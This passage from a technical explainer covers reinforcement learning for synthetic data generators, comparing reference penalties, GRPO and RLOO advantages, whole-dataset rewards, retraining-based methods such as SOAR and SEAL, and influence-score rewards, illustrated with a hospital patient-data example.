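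In a data generator, the penalty helps preserve properties of the data that the validation score does not measure. Suppose the original generator learned from real patients that potassium tends to rise as the kidneys fail, but the classifier relies mostly on age and haemoglobin. Generating patients with impossible potassium levels would then hardly lower the reward, and noisy updates could gradually destroy the relationship. The penalty discourages such changes unless they improve the score. It also discourages the generator from repeatedly producing one kind of patient that earns a high reward, and from fitting chance patterns in the 150 validation records.

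The penalty requires the hospital to keep a second copy of the generator, and it also discourages useful departures from the real data, such as extra examples of a rare disease. It doesn't protect privacy, because if the reference model has memorised real patients, the generator will incur little penalty for copying them.

Researchers who train reasoning models now often leave the penalty out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where that model is accurate. A program that checks mathematical answers is accurate everywhere, so it doesn't need this protection. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly sets $\beta$ to zero when training models on questions with known answers.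 A validation score falls between these cases. It directly measures a real learner's performance, but on only 150 patients, so the hospital has good reason to keep the penalty. *Optimsyn*, whose reward is an estimate of training value, keeps it and adds a bonus for varied output.

### A value function or a group of datasets

Standard PPO calculates advantages with a value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from the output so far. In the simplest version, the advantage of a cell is the final score minus the prediction made just before the generator filled it in. For the hospital, this network would have to predict from 900 finished patients how well a classifier will do once there are 2,000. Each training run gives it only one score to learn from. For language models, the value network is typically about as large as the policy, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out. Ahmadian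 and colleagues found that performance got steadily worse as PPO relied more on the value function's predictions.

*DeepSeekMath* replaced the value function with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy produces several outputs for the same prompt, and the advantage of each is

$$\hat A_k^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_k-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues recommend and Sundaram and colleagues used for their question writer, subtracts the average of the other rewards and does not divide:

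$$\hat A_k^{\text{RLOO}}=R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j.$$

Leaving out the dataset's own reward keeps the baseline independent of it, as the proof above requires. RLOO also recomputes its baseline at each step, whereas a moving average of past rewards lags behind as the generator improves.

Suppose the hospital generates four datasets and records how much each raises the validation score. The mean gain is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.0187.

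| Dataset | Gain | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.00 | −1.07 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.040 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.53 | −0.013 |

The two columns are proportional because subtracting the group mean gives the RLOO advantage times $(K-1)/K$, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The methods' advantages therefore differ only in the division.

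The next four datasets might be equally good, with gains of 0.0202, 0.0200, 0.0205 and 0.0201 that differ only because of the classifier's random seed. The GRPO advantages would again be 0, −1.07, 1.60 and −0.53, while the RLOO advantages would be 100 times smaller than before. GRPO divides by the spread, so it gives a group that differs only by noise the same weight as a group with real differences. RLOO helps here only because the noise is small. If random seeds alone moved the score by 0.02, RLOO would respond as strongly to noise as to real differences.

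For rewards of 0 or 1, the problem is mild. A group split seven to one has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split, though *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, warns that it is "tiny". With fractional rewards, such as gains in a validation score, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained language models to recommend films and rewarded each title by the share of Reddit users who had suggested it. In one run with per-group division, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. On another model, with tighter control of list length, the same reward worked and per-group division helped, so Li and colleagues treat the failure as a worst case.

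Dividing by the group's standard deviation does keep the steps from shrinking as the gains get smaller. One compromise is to divide by a standard deviation taken over many groups. The hospital usually has only one group per outer step, so it would need a running average over recent steps.

Both baselines also assume that a dataset does not affect the rewards of the others in its group. That fails if, for example, the hospital adds a bonus for differing from the other datasets. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO then rewards each output for lowering the rewards of the others in its group. A bonus based on pairwise differences keeps only a third of its intended weight in a group of four outputs, and none in a group of two. They trained a language model to reproduce the spread of human answers to survey questions, sampling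 two answers per question. GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while their corrected method lowered it to 0.08.

### One score for a whole dataset

A language model solving a mathematics problem gets one reward per answer, but a data generator gets only one per dataset. If the generator writes its patients $x_1,\dots,x_n$ independently, the logarithm of the dataset's probability is the sum of theirs, and the estimate becomes

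$$\big(R(D)-b\big)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log\pi_\psi(x_i).$$

Every patient in a dataset gets the same advantage, just as the 21 simulator settings shared one. If a high-scoring dataset includes fifty implausible patients, the update makes those more probable too.

The baseline subtracted from a dataset's reward also has to come from other datasets. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO learns nothing from a reward shared by every member of a group, since subtracting the mean leaves zero. Thrush and colleagues therefore pooled examples from different datasets into one group when they tested whole-dataset rewards as a comparison for their own method.

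Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, explain why long sequences of choices make policy gradients noisy. The variance of the gradient estimate is roughly the variance of the reward multiplied by the variance of $\nabla\log\pi$. Because $\nabla\log\pi$ is a sum with one term per choice, its variance grows almost in proportion to the number of choices. For datasets, the reward varies less as the dataset gets larger, which partly offsets this growth.

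Suppose the generator gives each patient diabetes with probability 0.30, and raising the share of diabetics by ten percentage points would raise the validation score by 0.01. Retraining the classifier adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Among datasets of 20 patients, chance moves the share of diabetics by about ten points, so its effect on the score is as large as the noise. Among datasets of 2,000 it moves the share by only one point, and the effect is a tenth of the noise. The number of datasets needed before the gradient is as large as its own error is about $2+n/21$:

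| Patients per dataset | Datasets needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3 |
| 200 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 97 |

Large datasets from the same generator are very similar, so most of the difference between their scores is noise. Dividing the scores by their spread also does the most harm in this case. The calculation covers only one adjustable parameter, and each additional parameter increases the resources needed.

In one experiment by Thrush and colleagues, the reward depended on how well a learner could predict a particular 32-character identifier after training on the generator's texts. With one reward per dataset, the generator never produced any part of the identifier more often than it had at the start, but it learned to write the identifier when each text received a separate metagradient reward. This test is unusually hard for whole-dataset rewards, because the generator did not initially produce the identifier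 and almost no dataset could stand out by chance.

The easiest remedy is to use smaller datasets during the search and generate a large one at the end, as Ruiz and colleagues did with 20 images at a time. The datasets cannot be too small, because a classifier trained on 20 patients would give much noisier scores than the calculation assumes. The hospital can also generate more datasets per update, or train several classifiers on each one and average their scores.

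Another remedy is to make the datasets differ on purpose. Salimans and colleagues randomly perturb the policy's weights instead of relying on random outputs. In the diabetes example, the hospital could raise the log-odds by 0.5 for one dataset and lower them by 0.5 for another. The shares would be about 41 and 21 per cent and the scores would differ by about 0.021, regardless of dataset size. The noise in that difference is 0.014, so the hospital learns more from one such pair than from dozens of ordinary datasets of 2,000.

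This works so well because there is only one number to perturb. In a network with millions of weights, most random changes do nothing useful, though Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty depends on how many directions affect the result, not on how many weights there are. Their method matched an established policy-gradient method on most Atari games, but used three to ten times as much data. They also replace the rewards with their ranks, which limits the influence of outliers but, like dividing by the spread, produces a full-sized update even when the rewards differ only by noise.

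The hospital could also divide the credit within a dataset using the corrected method of Gao and colleagues, which credits each member of a group with what it adds to the whole. The hospital would split 2,000 patients into ten blocks, train one classifier on all of them, and train ten more, each with a different block left out. A block's advantage would be ten times the drop in score when it is missing. The gradient is correct on average because the score without a block does not depend on what was in it. But this takes eleven training runs per dataset, and the factor of ten also multiplies the noise. Estimating each example's contribution directly, as the metagradient does, avoids the repeated training.

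### One complete outer step

The following pseudocode combines RLOO advantages with PPO's clipping and a reference penalty. The penalty uses the estimate from *DeepSeekMath*, which is zero when the generator and the reference assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

```
Given: generator π with weights ψ, frozen reference π_ref,
       real validation set V

π_old ← copy of π
for k = 1 to K:
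    D_k ← n patients sampled from π_old
    store the probability of every cell under π_old
    for s = 1 to m:
        h ← new learner trained on D_k with random seed s
        score[s] ← performance of h on V
    R_k ← average of score[1..m]

for k = 1 to K:
    A_k ← R_k − average of the other K − 1 rewards

repeat E times:
    for each minibatch of cells from D_1 ... D_K:
        for each cell c, belonging to dataset D_k:
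            ρ ← π(c | earlier cells) / π_old(c | earlier cells)
            u ← π_ref(c | earlier cells) / π(c | earlier cells)
            gain ← min(ρ · A_k, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_k)
            drift ← u − log(u) − 1
        ψ ← ψ + η · gradient of average(gain − β · drift)

save π and discard the learners
```

The program must treat the advantages as constants when it computes the gradient, as *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) specifies for its version of RLOO. With $K=8$ and $m=3$, the hospital trains 24 classifiers per outer step, which takes under half a minute.

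Published values are a starting point for some of the settings, though most come from language models that answer questions.

| Setting | Effect of a larger value | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| Group size $K$ | steadier comparison, more training runs | 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 8 in Li and colleagues |
| Passes per batch $E$ | more learning from each score, greater risk of overshooting | 1 in *DeepSeekMath* |
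| Clipping range $\epsilon$ | larger changes per batch | 0.2 was best in Schulman and colleagues |
| Penalty $\beta$ | generator stays closer to the reference | 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0 in Kabra and colleagues |
| Learning rate $\eta$ | faster but less stable updates | 0.000001 in *DeepSeekMath* |

The hospital cannot copy these numbers directly. *DeepSeekMath* balances its penalty of 0.04 against advantages with a typical size of 1. The RLOO advantages in the example above have a typical size of about 0.025, so the equivalent penalty would be about 0.001.

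When the generator writes free text, its designer must also decide how to account for output length. GRPO as first published divides each output's contribution to the loss by its length. Liu and colleagues show that this weakens the penalty on each token of a long, bad output, so bad outputs tend to grow longer during training. Dividing by a constant instead avoids this. The problem does not arise for the hospital's tables, which all have the same number of cells.

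The right number of patients and classifiers per dataset depends on how noisy the hospital's validation scores are, which it can measure before reinforcement learning starts. It can train its classifier ten times on one dataset, then once on each of ten datasets from the same generator. If the scores vary about as much in both cases, the datasets do not differ enough for the generator to learn from them. The hospital would then need smaller datasets, larger deliberate differences between them, or a less noisy score.

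## Measuring the reward by retraining the learner

The hospital can quickly train a new learner for every reward, but a single run for a language model can take minutes or hours on expensive hardware. Sundaram and colleagues point out that most projects in which language models write their own practice questions therefore use a substitute reward that takes less compute. Their own method, SOAR, does retrain the learner, as does SEAL, the self-adapting model of Zweiger and colleagues.

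### Practice questions for unsolved problems

Language models often learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the update makes the correct solutions more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. SOAR tests whether a model can overcome this by writing easier questions for itself.

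Sundaram and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, 128 attempts at each problem in three collections of competition mathematics, and kept the problems it never solved. This left 719 problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench. They split each set in half at random. For MATH and HARP, they used one half for validation and the other for testing. They trained no generator on OlympiadBench, keeping it to test whether the generated questions help with other problems.

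The generator and the learner (the paper calls them teacher and student) both start as copies of the same model. At each outer step, the generator writes 256 questions with answers, which form four datasets of 64. The prompt is always the same. It contains no example problems because the generator often copied them in early trials. The generator is also never given the hard problems.

A copy of the learner then trains on one dataset for ten updates. Each update uses eight questions and 32 attempted solutions to each, so one run involves 2,560 solutions. The program counts a solution as correct if it matches the generator's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Afterwards the learner makes one attempt at each of 64 hard problems from the validation set. The program discards the trained learner, returns to the original weights and repeats the run three more times. The reward for dataset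 $k$ is the average gain over the four runs:

$$R_k=\frac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}\Big[\mathrm{Acc}(\theta'_{k,j},Q)-\mathrm{Acc}(\theta,Q)\Big]$$

$Q$ is the set of 64 hard problems, $\theta$ the learner's starting weights, and $\theta'_{k,j}$ its weights after the $j$-th run. All 64 questions in the dataset share this reward, and RLOO compares the four datasets with one another.

Some of the generator's outputs contain no readable question or answer. The program throws these out and samples again, which changes the distribution that the update should use. If $S$ is the set of readable outputs, an accepted output $z$ has probability $\pi(z)/\pi(S)$, and the derivative of its logarithm gains an extra term, $-\nabla\log\pi(S)$. This term is the same for every output. RLOO's advantages always sum to zero, so it cancels:

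$$\sum_k A_k\big(\nabla\log\pi(z_k)-\nabla\log\pi(S)\big)=\sum_k A_k\nabla\log\pi(z_k)$$

The hospital could use the same method to reject impossible patient records, such as a man with a pregnancy code, before its classifier trains on them. With plain REINFORCE, the advantages don't necessarily sum to zero, so the update would need a correction.

### Short training runs and promotion

In ten updates, the learner goes through its 64 questions little more than once. To measure the final results, Sundaram and colleagues trained learners for up to 1,500 updates, which took about 12 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs). A search of 200 outer steps with 16 runs each needs 3,200 rewards. If every reward had required a full run, the search would have taken about 400 days on their 32 GPUs.

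A short run only has to rank the datasets correctly, and a single epoch was enough for that in the car-counting task of Ruiz and colleagues. But a short run can also favour data that help at first and do harm later. Sundaram and colleagues saw something similar when choosing how to train their final learners. Learners trained on 128 ordinary MATH questions before the hard HARP problems improved quickly and then suddenly got worse, so a reward measured during the improvement would have been misleading. Mixing the easy and hard problems throughout training gave much steadier results, and they used this method for HARP and OlympiadBench. For MATH, where training in sequence caused no such problem, the final learners were trained on the synthetic questions for 64 updates before the hard problems.

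Resetting the learner after each run keeps the rewards comparable. But if the learner always starts from the same point, the reward doesn't push the generator toward more advanced questions. SOAR therefore sometimes promotes a trained learner, making it the starting point for later runs. It does this when the average reward over the last three outer steps exceeds 0.01, a gain of one percentage point. It promotes the learner with the median score among those trained on the highest-reward dataset, which avoids promoting the luckiest run. It also saves the 64 questions in that dataset.

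After a promotion the rewards fall, because the generator now has to improve a better learner. In one HARP search, they rose between steps 18 and 27, fell after the promotion, and rose again between steps 80 and 86. The questions also changed, from word problems to short algebra and calculus exercises. Sundaram's *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability* includes an example that asks for the area of a one-metre path around a garden. Another asks for $x$ in an equation that also contains an unknown $y$, and gives the answer as 3.

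No search had more than four promotions, so the saved collections held between 128 and 256 questions. Generators trained without promotion wrote less useful questions.

### Results on the hard problems

For the main test, new learners trained on both the saved questions and the hard validation problems. Reusing the validation problems is legitimate once the search is over, as long as the test problems stay separate. The hospital could likewise add its 150 validation patients to the final classifier's training data.

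The table gives pass@32, the percentage of test problems that a learner solves at least once in 32 attempts, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 ± 0.0 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| Hard problems, four times the sampling | 12.4 ± 7.4 | – | – |
| Hard problems and promoted questions | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 | 10.6 ± 2.7 (from MATH), 12.0 ± 3.0 (from HARP) |
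| Hard problems and 128 new questions from the trained generator | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 9.0 ± 4.0 (from MATH), 11.1 ± 2.9 (from HARP) |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH questions | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |

Sundaram and colleagues explain that the untrained model scores above zero because it can still solve a problem after failing it 128 times. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53 per cent chance of failing all of the first 128 and a 15 per cent chance of solving it at least once in the next 32.

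The promoted questions raised pass@32 by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP, compared with training on the hard problems alone. On OlympiadBench, questions from the MATH search gave a gain of 3.7 points and those from the HARP search 5.1. The promoted learners did almost as well without further training, scoring 18.1 per cent on MATH and 11.8 on HARP.

The results for promoted questions come from only two searches per benchmark, chosen from those with several promotions, so they might overstate the gain. The results for new questions from the trained generators are a fairer test because they cover all four searches on each benchmark. They were about as good, so the choice of searches probably explains little of the gain.

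The comparison with extra sampling is less conclusive. Giving the learner 128 attempts per hard problem instead of 32 raised pass@32 by 2.8 points, but the results varied greatly between runs. The promoted questions lead extra sampling by 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.7 if each average comes from six runs. On a single attempt the two methods are nearly equal, at 1.7 per cent for the promoted questions and 1.4 for extra sampling. Extra sampling also used less computation than SOAR. It should take at most four times as long as an ordinary run, or 384 GPU-hours, while a SOAR search takes over 1,500. But training longer on the hard problems alone made the learner worse, so more computation would not necessarily have closed the gap.

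SOAR is much less useful to anyone who already has easier questions. On MATH, 128 real questions worked at least as well as the synthetic ones. On HARP, the promoted questions matched 128 real MATH questions and beat 128 real HARP questions, which gave only 8.7 per cent.

Learners also improved when trained on questions from an untrained copy of the generator, so reinforcement learning was not the only source of the gain. The best of these runs did about as well as the best runs with a trained generator. Trained generators produced good results more reliably on MATH and HARP, but the difference was smaller on OlympiadBench. The generators had learned something about writing questions, but training did not make them any better at solving the hard problems themselves. All the published experiments use the 3-billion-parameter model, though Sundaram mentions newer results with 8-billion-parameter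 models that show the same trends.

### Rewarding difficulty instead of progress

To test whether the retraining was necessary, Sundaram and colleagues trained three more generators with a cheaper reward. The learner attempts each synthetic question 32 times, and the question earns

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0\\ 1-s & \text{if } s>0,\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the share of attempts that match the generator's answer. The dataset's reward is the average over its 64 questions. Sundaram and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula favours quite hard questions. If the learner's true success rate is $p$, the expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^{32}$, which is highest when $p$ is about 11 per cent. The calculation needs 2,048 attempted solutions per dataset and no training, whereas SOAR needs 10,240 solutions and four training runs.

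Learners trained on 128 questions from these generators averaged 14.1 per cent on MATH, 9.6 on HARP and 9.1 on OlympiadBench. One of the three generators produced questions that gave the learner little or no improvement on any of the three benchmarks, while others produced very effective questions. No generator trained on the learner's progress failed like this, but one failure in three is little evidence about how often the reward that takes less compute fails.

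The difference is clearer in the questions themselves. Sundaram and colleagues measured the questions' diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct questions a set contains based on how similar they are to each other. A set of 128 copies of one question would score 1, and 128 unrelated questions would score 128. They also had a stronger language model, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, judge whether each question was well-posed (complete and solvable) and whether its answer was right.

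| Source of questions | Vendi score | Well-posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 34.91 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Generators rewarded for progress | 31.99 (MATH), 34.66 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| Promoted questions | 28.33 | 64.6% | 32.8% |
| Generators rewarded for difficulty | 10.82 | 63.5% | 55.5% |

The difficulty reward scores each question separately, so a generator can keep earning it with variations on one successful type of question. Repetition earns less when the reward is the learner's progress, because the fiftieth similar question teaches the learner little.

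Two thirds of the promoted questions had a wrong answer or no valid answer, yet training on them helped the learner. They may have taught it to format its answers properly. During training, a solution earns 120 points for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one in the required format, so the learner is rewarded for good formatting even when the answer supplied with the question is wrong. But the hard problems offer the same 10 points, and training on them alone helped much less.

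Sundaram and colleagues conclude that well-posed, varied questions matter more than correct answers. Their experiment shows that most of the answers need not be correct, but it cannot show how much correctness matters, because the generators with the most correct answers also had the least varied questions. A direct test would keep the promoted questions and correct the wrong answers, though this is possible only for questions that have an answer.

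### How noisy the reward is

With 64 validation problems, each correct answer is worth 1.6 percentage points, which is already more than the promotion threshold. If a trained learner's true accuracy is 3 per cent, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03\times0.97}{64}}\approx0.021,$$

or about 2.1 points, twice the threshold. A single run therefore says very little about a dataset.

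Part of this error cancels because all 16 learners in an outer step answer the same 64 problems. If the problems happen to be easier than usual, all four datasets get higher rewards, and RLOO subtracts the common increase. The starting learner's score cancels in the same way. The problems can still favour one dataset over another. For example, a dataset full of geometry questions will get too high a reward if the 64 problems include an unusual amount of geometry.

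Averaging four runs per dataset reduces the noise from training, since each run samples different solutions and ends with a slightly different learner. If every problem were equally hard, the standard error would fall from 2.1 points to about 1.1, and the difference between two datasets would have a standard error of 1.5. The true difference between two sets of questions from the same generator is probably smaller than that, so any one update may favour the wrong dataset. The search relies on a slight tendency to favour the better dataset adding up over 200 updates.

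More runs on the same problems cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample. SOAR therefore draws a new sample of 64 problems at every step, so that sampling errors average out over the search. But it always draws from the same validation set, which has 359 problems for MATH, so the generator can still overfit to those.

The promotion rule averages 48 runs, but these use only three draws of problems. The standard error of this average is between about 0.3 and 1.2 points. It would be at the low end if all the problems were equally hard, and at the high end if the learners always solved only the same 3 per cent of problems, because repeated runs on the same draw would then add no information. Early in the search, a lucky draw can exaggerate a gain but can hardly create one, because the original model solves only about 0.3 per cent of these problems on a single attempt. After a promotion, the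 starting learner solves more of them, so an unlucky draw when measuring it can make the other learners appear to have improved.

The hospital benefits more from reusing its validation patients, because its classifiers agree about most of them. If two classifiers are each 80 per cent accurate, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4.6 points when they are tested on separate groups of 150 patients, but 2.6 points when they are tested on the same 150 and disagree about 15 of them. Training each classifier with several random seeds would not reduce the 2.6 points much, since that error mostly reflects which patients are in the validation set. The hospital also uses the same 150 patients at every step, so the error does not average out across steps.

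### A model that writes its own study notes

SEAL uses one language model as both generator and learner. In the main experiment, the model reads a passage from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions, and writes a list of the passage's implications. It then trains on the passage and this list, and answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. The share of correct answers is the reward for the list.

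Zweiger and colleagues tried PPO and GRPO but found the training unstable. They don't establish why, but in their method each update to the generator also changes the learner, so a reward measured before the update may no longer be accurate for the updated model. SOAR mostly avoids this problem because its learner's starting weights change only at a promotion.

They settled on a simpler method called ReST-EM. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five sets of notes, and each set gets three training runs with different random seeds. The program keeps the set with the best average score and fine-tunes the model to write notes like the 50 winners. With $r_{ij}=1$ for the winning notes $e_{ij}$ on passage $c_i$ and 0 for the rest, the update follows

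$$\frac{1}{250}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\sum_{j=1}^{5}r_{ij}\,\nabla\log\pi(e_{ij}\mid c_i).$$

This is REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. It never directly lowers the probability of bad notes, and the winner's margin doesn't affect the update. A passage has only about five questions, so the winning notes may have won by a single answer. Fine-tuning on 50 winners at once reduces the effect of luck, because the model learns mainly what the winners have in common.

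After training Qwen2.5-7B for two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested it on 200 new passages with 974 questions. They tested it with a separate training run for each passage and with a single run on all 200.

| Training data | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passages only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and notes from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
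| Passages and notes from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages and notes after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The fairest measure of what reinforcement learning added is the improvement over the untrained model's notes, which was 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 points for all 200 passages together. The trained model's notes also scored higher than notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, by 0.7 points for single passages and 4.4 points for all 200 together. The 4.4-point lead is more convincing than the 0.7-point lead, which could easily be chance because the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points.

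Reinforcement learning also tended to make the notes longer and more detailed, so Zweiger and colleagues tried asking for this in the prompt. Without reinforcement learning, a prompt for a long list of implications scored 49.3 per cent, and a prompt to rewrite the passage in several ways scored 49.4. Both beat the model trained with the original prompt. Reinforcement learning still improved these scores, raising rewriting to 55.6 per cent but long lists only to 51.8. The question-and-answer prompt started lowest and gained most, rising from 37.3 to 48.7. It therefore makes sense to try several prompts before retraining a learner hundreds of times.

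In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose how to train on small visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. It could rotate, flip or resize the examples, and set the learning rate and the number of epochs. The model proposed 15 configurations for each of 11 puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned it on those that led to a correct answer. On eight new puzzles, the number of successful configurations rose from 8 of 40 (20 per cent) to 29 of 40 (72.5 per cent). A single configuration designed by people solved all eight, but Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that it could solve. The model could therefore succeed without adapting its choices to each puzzle.

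SEAL's reward requires questions with known answers for every training passage, which rules out most ordinary text. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while it can still see the passage. They also found that when the model kept its updated weights from one passage to the next, it gradually forgot the earlier passages. SEAL and SOAR both train a separate copy for each trial when they compute rewards, which prevents this forgetting from affecting the comparison.

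### The cost of retraining

The published settings allow a rough comparison of the two methods.

| | SOAR | SEAL, passage experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets per outer step | 4 | 250 |
| Training runs per dataset | 4 | 3 |
| Training runs per outer step | 16 | 750 |
| Outer steps | 200 | 2 |
| Total training runs | 3,200 | 1,500 |
| Hardware and time | 32 GPUs for 48–60 hours | 2 GPUs for about 12 hours |
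| GPU-hours | 1,536–1,920 | about 24 |
| GPU time per training run | 29–36 minutes | about 1 minute |

The time per run includes the rest of the search, such as writing the questions. SOAR's list of settings also gives the generator a batch size of 2. If this means two groups of four datasets per step, the number of runs doubles and the time per run halves. HARP searches may also have needed fewer steps, since Sundaram and colleagues evaluated those generators after step 170.

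Most of the difference comes from how the learner trains. In SEAL, the learner fine-tunes on a short list of sentences, adjusting only a small set of added weights, and then answers roughly five questions. Zweiger and colleagues report that each evaluation takes 30 to 45 seconds. In SOAR, the learner itself trains by reinforcement learning, so it must generate 2,560 solutions of up to 1,024 tokens each before it is evaluated.

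A single SOAR search uses as much GPU time as 16 to 20 full training runs of the final learner. Sundaram and colleagues ran four searches for each of two benchmarks, which comes to 12,000 to 15,000 GPU-hours before any of the comparisons. Much of this comes from repeating each training run four times. With one run per dataset, the same GPU time would cover up to four times as many datasets, but each reward would be noisier. Which is better depends on how much of the variation between scores comes from training and how much from the datasets, as in the hospital's test with ten classifiers. New datasets are the better use of GPU time if the datasets differ, but if most of the variation comes from training, repeating a run on an old dataset is about as informative as making a new one.

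As published, SOAR uses roughly two GPU-hours to compute each reward, which covers 64 questions. The metagradient method of Thrush and colleagues computes a separate reward for every example after a single training run.

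## Estimating each example's contribution

SOAR and SEAL treat the learner as a black box, so every reward takes at least one training run. If the learner trains by following gradients, those gradients can be used to estimate how each example would change the validation loss. This estimate, called an influence score, can give each example its own reward without a separate training run. The hospital's tree-based classifier has no gradients, so the hospital would have to compute the scores with a different learner, such as logistic regression or a small neural network, and hope that examples that improve that model also improve the classifier.

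### Gradients that point the same way

One step of ordinary gradient descent on an example $z$ moves the learner's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the step is small, the validation loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{val}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta).$$

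When the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, their dot product is positive and training on the example lowers the validation loss. Suppose a learner has two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient of the validation loss is (3, 1). An artificial patient A with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, so training on A should lower the validation loss by about 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. Patient B has a dot product of zero, so training on B makes no difference. Patient C has a dot product of −5, so training on C should raise the loss by 0.05.

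| Patient | Gradient | Dot product, gradient descent | Dot product, Adam | Cosine, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| B | (−1, 3) | 0 | 2.7 | 0.28 |
| C | (−2, 1) | −5 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. (It also averages in earlier gradients, which this example ignores.) If recent gradients typically have size 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, patient C's direction changes from (−2, 1) to (−0.2, 1), and the dot product becomes 0.4. Training on patient C therefore helps slightly under Adam, though it would do harm under ordinary gradient descent, and patient B becomes the most useful of the three.

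*Optimsyn* scores each example by the cosine of the angle between the validation gradient and Adam's direction, because the length of Adam's steps varies and the cosine doesn't depend on length. Patient A therefore gets the highest score, even though training on A would hardly change the learner.

All these scores estimate a change in loss. An example that only makes the learner more confident in answers that were already right lowers the loss but doesn't change accuracy.

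### Influence as a reward

*Montessori-Instruct* (2024) measured each example's influence directly by training the student for one step on a single instruction and response and recording how much the loss on a reference set changed. It then paired examples that lowered the loss with examples that raised it, keeping which example was better but not by how much. It trained the generator on the resulting 6,792 pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better output in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

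After two rounds, a student trained on the generator's data won 56.8 per cent of comparisons against one trained on data from the original generator. A student trained on data from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, won 55.0 per cent. Scoring examples by influence also worked slightly better than scoring them by GPT-4o's quality ratings, with win rates of 54.9 and 53.4 per cent after one round. The method added 5.8 seconds of processing per example.

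*Optimsyn*, from April 2026, uses influence as a reward for reinforcement learning. Its policy is an 8-billion-parameter language model that reads a document and writes a rubric, a list of requirements for a question and answer about that document. One rubric, for a text on medieval hospitals, requires each question to specify the type of hospital. A frozen model with 235 billion parameters then writes one question and answer that follow the rubric. The reward is

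$$R=V\cdot I-0.1\,(1-V),$$

where $I$ is the influence score. $V$ is 1 if the output passes automatic checks for format, triviality and safety, and 0 if it fails. An invalid output therefore earns −0.1.

*Optimsyn* rescales the influence scores so that the lowest in a batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Even the most harmful valid example then gets a higher reward than an invalid one. Rescaling also removes information about whether a whole batch is good or bad, though this matters little because GRPO only compares the five rubrics for each document with one another.

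The gradients come from a learner that has trained briefly on early synthetic data. Processing about 20,000 samples takes 10 hours on eight GPUs, or roughly 14 GPU-seconds per sample. SOAR uses two GPU-hours per reward.

### Results in the humanities and medicine

The learner was Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without instruction training. *Optimsyn* compares its synthetic data with other public training sets and with Qwen3-8B-Instruct, a version of the model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. The scores are percentages.

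| Benchmark | Before training | *Optimsyn* | Best other dataset | Qwen3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanities and social sciences** | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro | 22.83 | 56.96 | 52.76 | 49.87 |
| SuperGPQA | 20.77 | 26.07 | 24.60 | 23.44 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.70 | 7.85 | 8.29 | 4.66 |
| BBH | 35.62 | 75.65 | 76.32 | 85.21 |
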